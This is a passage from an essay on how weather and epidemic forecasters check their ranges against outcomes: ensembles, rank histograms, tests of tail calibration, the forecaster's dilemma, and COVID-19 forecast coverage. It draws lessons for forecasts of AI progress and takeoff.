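The test that holds out whole families of models is easy to apply to AI forecasts. For example, Cotra's model, Davidson's and GATE would count as one family. But the test would not have exposed the assumption of slow algorithmic progress that all of Cotra's anchors shared.

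AI forecasters could also treat human choices as the IPCC does. The IPCC publishes a separate temperature range for each path of greenhouse gas concentrations and gives no probabilities for the paths, which depend on what governments and companies do. Forecasts of AI progress often combine uncertainty about the technology with guesses about investment and regulation. Separate ranges for continued investment, a collapse in spending and a government slowdown would help planners distinguish the two.

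## Weather and epidemic forecasts: testing tails against many outcomes

Climate scientists have to wait decades to test their ranges against outcomes, but weather forecasters get new outcomes every day. They can measure how often the actual weather falls outside an ensemble's range, correct the ensemble, and measure again. Epidemic forecasters did something similar every week during the COVID-19 pandemic.

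### How a weather centre makes an ensemble

Nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors at the start of a forecast grow as it runs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs its model 51 times, once as a control and 50 times with slight changes (*Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa*, 2024).

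*Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes how ECMWF produces the changes. ECMWF makes several alternative estimates of the current weather and uses the differences between them. It also adds random combinations of singular vectors, which are patterns of small changes that grow quickly. It tunes the size of these changes so that the ensemble's spread matches the actual errors of its forecasts. Past outcomes therefore help to set the spread of a weather ensemble, but there are no past takeoffs to use in tuning a set of AI forecasts.

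### Building a rank histogram

A rank histogram shows how often real outcomes fall at each position within a set of forecasts. To make one, a forecaster might sort 51 forecasts of tomorrow's temperature in one city from coldest to warmest. The real temperature can then fall in one of 52 places: below all the forecasts, in one of the 50 gaps between neighbours, or above them all. The forecaster records the place, repeats this for many days and cities, and plots the share of outcomes in each place.

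If reality is exchangeable with the members, each place gets 1/52 of the outcomes, or 1.9%, for the same reason as in the 1/(M + 1) rule. The temperature should therefore fall outside the members' range 2/52 of the time, or 3.8%. In 1,000 forecasts, that is about 38 misses, 19 on each side.

*IRENE* (2026), a paper on short-range rain forecasts for Italy, explains how to read a histogram that isn't flat. A U shape means the members are too close together, so too many outcomes fall beyond them. A dome means they are too far apart, and a slope means the forecasts are too high or too low on average. For a planner, a U shape is a warning that the most extreme member is an unreliable limit, and a dome suggests that that member goes too far.

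But a U can also appear when the spread is right. Suppose the forecasts are too warm by one standard deviation at half of the weather stations and too cold by the same amount at the other half. With 51 members, the temperature then falls outside the range about 13% of the time instead of 3.8%. Pooling all the stations gives equal numbers of misses on each side, which looks like a lack of spread. Correcting the bias at each station would fix the problem, while widening the ensemble would only hide it. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* argues more generally that rank-based checks are not enough to establish reliability.

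### How often reality falls outside the members

For the best ensembles, the share of outcomes that fall outside the forecast range is close to ideal when the outcomes are weather averaged over grid boxes. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), between 3.1% and 5.5% of outcomes fell outside an AI-based ensemble's range one day ahead, where 4% would be ideal. Ensembles are often too narrow in short forecasts and better in longer ones. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) found U-shaped histograms six hours ahead that flattened by days 10 to 15, and ECMWF's ensemble behaved similarly.

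The results are much worse at individual weather stations. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) compared 50 ECMWF forecasts of the next day's strongest wind with measurements from 228 stations in Germany. The range of the 50 forecasts should have contained the measured wind 96.1% of the time, but contained it only 43.4% of the time. This is probably partly because a forecast averages over the hills, woods and streets in a grid box, while a station measures the wind in one spot. Treating the strongest forecast as the worst case would have given a poor bound at those stations.

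Forecasters correct such errors by comparing past forecasts with past outcomes. A common method fits a smooth probability distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble's average and spread. In *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting* (2024), ECMWF's range contained only 31.1% of daytime measurements of solar radiation. Every correction method brought this close to the intended 96.1%, but made the ranges much wider.

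Correction does not always work so well. In *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models* (2024), the uncorrected ECMWF wind forecasts covered between 38% and 70% of outcomes, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. The best corrections raised coverage to only about 74%, against a target of 96.2%. Correction can also make the range too wide. *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks* (2023) reports one method whose upper and lower limits were so extreme that too few outcomes fell near them.

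AI forecasters cannot take a standard correction factor from weather or epidemic forecasts, because the right factor depends on what is being forecast and they can find it only from a record of outcomes. In *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2013), the average range had to grow almost fourfold, from 1.4 to 5.3 °C, to raise coverage from 30% to 89%. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026), one method raised the coverage of wind forecasts from 59% to 94% by making the range 2.3 times as wide.

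A forecast can have good coverage without being informative. *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) found that two corrected forecasts came within one percentage point of their intended coverage, on average, but so did a forecast based only on the historical record, not current weather.

### Why good overall coverage can hide a bad tail

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who passes the usual tests perfectly but is wrong about extremes. Suppose a river's highest level each year is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre above a mark. The forecaster tosses a coin each year. After heads, they forecast that the level is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 metre, and after tails, anywhere from 0 to 2 metres.

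The forecaster's 90% interval is −0.9 to 0.9 metres after heads and 0.1 to 1.9 metres after tails. Each contains the real level exactly 90% of the time. Every other central interval also contains the real level as often as it should, and over many years the equivalent of a rank histogram is flat. But the river has a 10% chance of rising above 0.9 metres, and the forecaster puts that chance at 5% after heads and 55% after tails, for an average of 30%. A planner who relied on the forecaster's perfect coverage would expect three times as many high floods as there are.

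Allen and colleagues therefore test the tail separately, in two parts. One part checks whether outcomes cross a high threshold t as often as forecast:

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast chances of exceeding t.

The ratio should be close to 1. For the river it is 10/30, or one third.

The other part checks severity, meaning how far outcomes go past the threshold once they cross it. If F(y) is the forecast chance of an outcome no higher than y, each outcome above the threshold gets the value

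z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose a forecast gives a 4% chance of more than 15 mm of rain and a 1% chance of more than 25 mm, and 25 mm falls. Then z is (0.99 − 0.96)/0.04, or 0.75. If the forecasts are right, the z values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a quarter of them should be above 0.75. If half are above 0.75, heavy rain tends to be heavier than forecast.

Tests of both occurrence and severity are necessary because a forecaster can predict the right number of floods but underestimate their depth, or get the depths right and the number wrong. Counting how often AI progress exceeds forecasters' limits tests only occurrence. A planner also needs to know how far past the limits it goes.

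### A test on European rain

Allen and colleagues applied the test to 81,548 of ECMWF's one-day rain forecasts, covering 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, which are roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements. At that rate, about 400 of the outcomes would be above 15 mm.

The tail of the original 51-member ensemble was badly wrong, and the error grew as the threshold rose. This is partly unavoidable, because an ensemble taken literally assigns zero probability to anything above its highest member. A statistical correction based on the logistic distribution, a common choice for rain, made the forecasts much more reliable overall, but the tail was still too thin and failed both parts of the test at 10 and 15 mm.

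A correction based on the generalized extreme value distribution, which was designed for extremes, did much better. The table shows its p-values, the chances of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the forecasts were right.

| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Allen and colleagues conclude that these forecasts are calibrated in the tail, but the results are mixed. The forecasts clearly fail the test for severity at 5 mm, and their calibration for occurrence is doubtful at 15 mm. The calculation treats every forecast as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values for these mismatches are probably too low.

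The logistic forecasts were about 1% better than the others on a standard measure of overall accuracy, so anyone using that measure to choose between the two corrections would have picked the one with the wrong tail.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasters only on the days when something extreme happened rewards whoever always predicts disaster. They point out that the press and public judge forecasters this way after financial crises and earthquakes.

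In their example, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. One forecaster predicts the first part perfectly. Another always forecasts the long-run average, which is zero. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction. The table gives the forecasters' average errors and a weighted score explained below. Lower numbers are better.

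| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes | Weighted score for the upper tail, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.018 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the largest error over all cases but the smallest on the extreme ones. When an outcome reaches 2, most of it is usually due to bad luck, so the perfect forecast averages only about 0.7. The extremist's forecast averages about 3.2, which is closer to 2. The extremist's advantage on extreme cases disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extremes.

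*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the risk. They lose nothing by exaggerating in quiet times and get great credit when disaster strikes. Lerch and colleagues note that sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted does not cause this problem. For example, evaluators can examine all the days with a storm warning without the bias that comes from examining only the days with a storm.

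They also describe scores that emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. One is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

For each level z, F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome will be z or lower. 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual outcome y was z or lower, and 0 if it was higher. The score squares the difference between the two, multiplies it by the weight w(z), and adds up the results over all levels. The weight is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it, so only the forecast's upper tail affects the score. Every case is still scored, including those where the outcome stayed below the threshold.

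If a river exceeds its flood level on one day in 100, a forecaster who always gives a 90% chance of a flood has a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, on flood days. One who always gives the correct 1% has a penalty of 0.99², or 0.98, on those days. Over all days, the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.80 and the second's is 0.01, because the average also counts false alarms.

The weighted score only partly tests the tail. In the table, the perfect forecaster scores almost the same as the one who ignores all current information. Allen and colleagues also cite a proof that no score of this general kind can reliably detect a wrong tail, because some forecast with the wrong tail will always score almost as well as the true one. The score helps discourage exaggeration, but a planner still needs the separate checks of occurrence and severity.

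### Training models to get the tail right

Forecasters can also target the tail when training a model. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) did this for three-day forecasts of UK wind speed in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme. Models normally learn by minimising a score for overall accuracy. In some runs they added a penalty for errors in tail calibration, and in others they put extra weight on the threshold-weighted score.

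For a simple statistical model, the tail penalty reduced the error in tail calibration by 65%. But it almost tripled the error in overall calibration, which had started low, and reduced overall accuracy by nearly 5%. The weighted score reduced the tail error by 45%, increased the overall calibration error by 14%, and hardly affected accuracy.

Wessel and colleagues also trained a neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements. All 100 versions had nearly the same accuracy and good overall calibration, but some forecast the tail reasonably well and others very poorly. So models with the same design, data and general record can differ by chance alone in how reliable they are about extremes. The researchers wanted to study stronger winds but did not have enough data.

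### COVID-19 surges

Weather behaves much the same from year to year, so past forecast errors are a good guide to future ones. Epidemics are less stable. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and combined them into one.

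The combined forecast did well for deaths. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, checked forecasts one to four weeks ahead for the 50 states, from April 2020 to October 2021. The combined forecast's 95% interval contained the reported deaths 90% of the time, while coverage for the individual models they examined ranged from 31% to 93%. Its coverage fell below 80% in some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, and was 95% or more in others, including those in Louisiana and Michigan, where its intervals were very wide.

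Case forecasts failed more seriously. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) report in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that as the winter wave began in November 2020, reported cases fell within the combined forecast's 95% interval in fewer than half of the states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell sharply again in later surges, and the CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, published as the Omicron variant spread, reported cases fell outside the interval in most places at every forecast horizon.

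Selecting surges after the fact makes any forecaster look worse, for the reason Lerch and colleagues gave, and Cramer and colleagues also warn against judging models only at turning points. This could explain some of the drop in coverage for the death forecasts, but it is a much less likely explanation for the case forecasts. A correct 95% interval misses 5% of outcomes. Even if all those misses happened during surges, coverage during surges could fall below 50% only if surges made up less than a tenth of all forecasts. The growth phases of the winter, Delta and Omicron waves probably took up more than a tenth of the 17 months, though coverage was not below 50% throughout them.

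The models mostly assumed that conditions would stay the same. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated allowed for people changing their behaviour during the forecast period. A simple baseline that predicted no change beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, but only because its intervals were wider. One team had coverage of at least 90% at every geographic scale, but it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record is no evidence of how it would have handled the next two surges.

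### How many outcomes a tail test needs

A forecast range that has never missed may just not have been tested against enough outcomes. If the true chance of a miss is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with having seen no misses, which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Independent outcomes without a miss | Highest miss rate still reasonably possible |
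|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A planner who wants to know that progress will exceed some limit less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 independent outcomes, none of them above the limit. Testing severity takes even more data, because only outcomes beyond the threshold count. Collecting 300 outcomes above the 99.5th percentile takes about 60,000 forecasts. ECMWF's data for central Europe contain that many, but they provide less evidence than independent forecasts would, because one storm can hit several stations at once.

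AI forecasters have a few dozen outcomes to test their forecasts against, and many of them depend on the same new models. Suppose 40 AI questions are as strongly correlated as those in the earlier example, where one surprise decided many questions. They would then provide only about as much evidence as three independent outcomes. Even if the forecasts missed none of the 40, the true miss rate could still reasonably be as high as 63%.

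AI forecasters can still use the weather forecasters' methods for short-range questions. They could set high thresholds in advance, publish the chance of exceeding each one, and apply a threshold-weighted score to every question. Scoring every question would avoid giving too much credit to people who predicted one famous surprise, such as AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Somebody who always expects very fast progress would score well on that question but lose points on benchmarks where progress was slower than forecast.

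Checking ranges against many outcomes can't test a forecast of takeoff, which will happen at most once. A forecaster whose ranges miss 95% of the time could still produce one that contains the outcome. Takeoff would also change the conditions in which AI forecasters had built up their record. The COVID-19 case forecasts failed when the trend changed, which is when planners needed them most, and AI ranges with a good record could fail in the same way.

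Forecasts of deaths held up better partly because reported cases gave forecasters some warning. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies might give similar warning of a takeoff, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early attempt at such a measurement. But epidemiologists had seen deaths follow cases many times before they relied on the pattern, while nobody has yet observed whether a takeoff follows a speed-up in research, or how long that would take.
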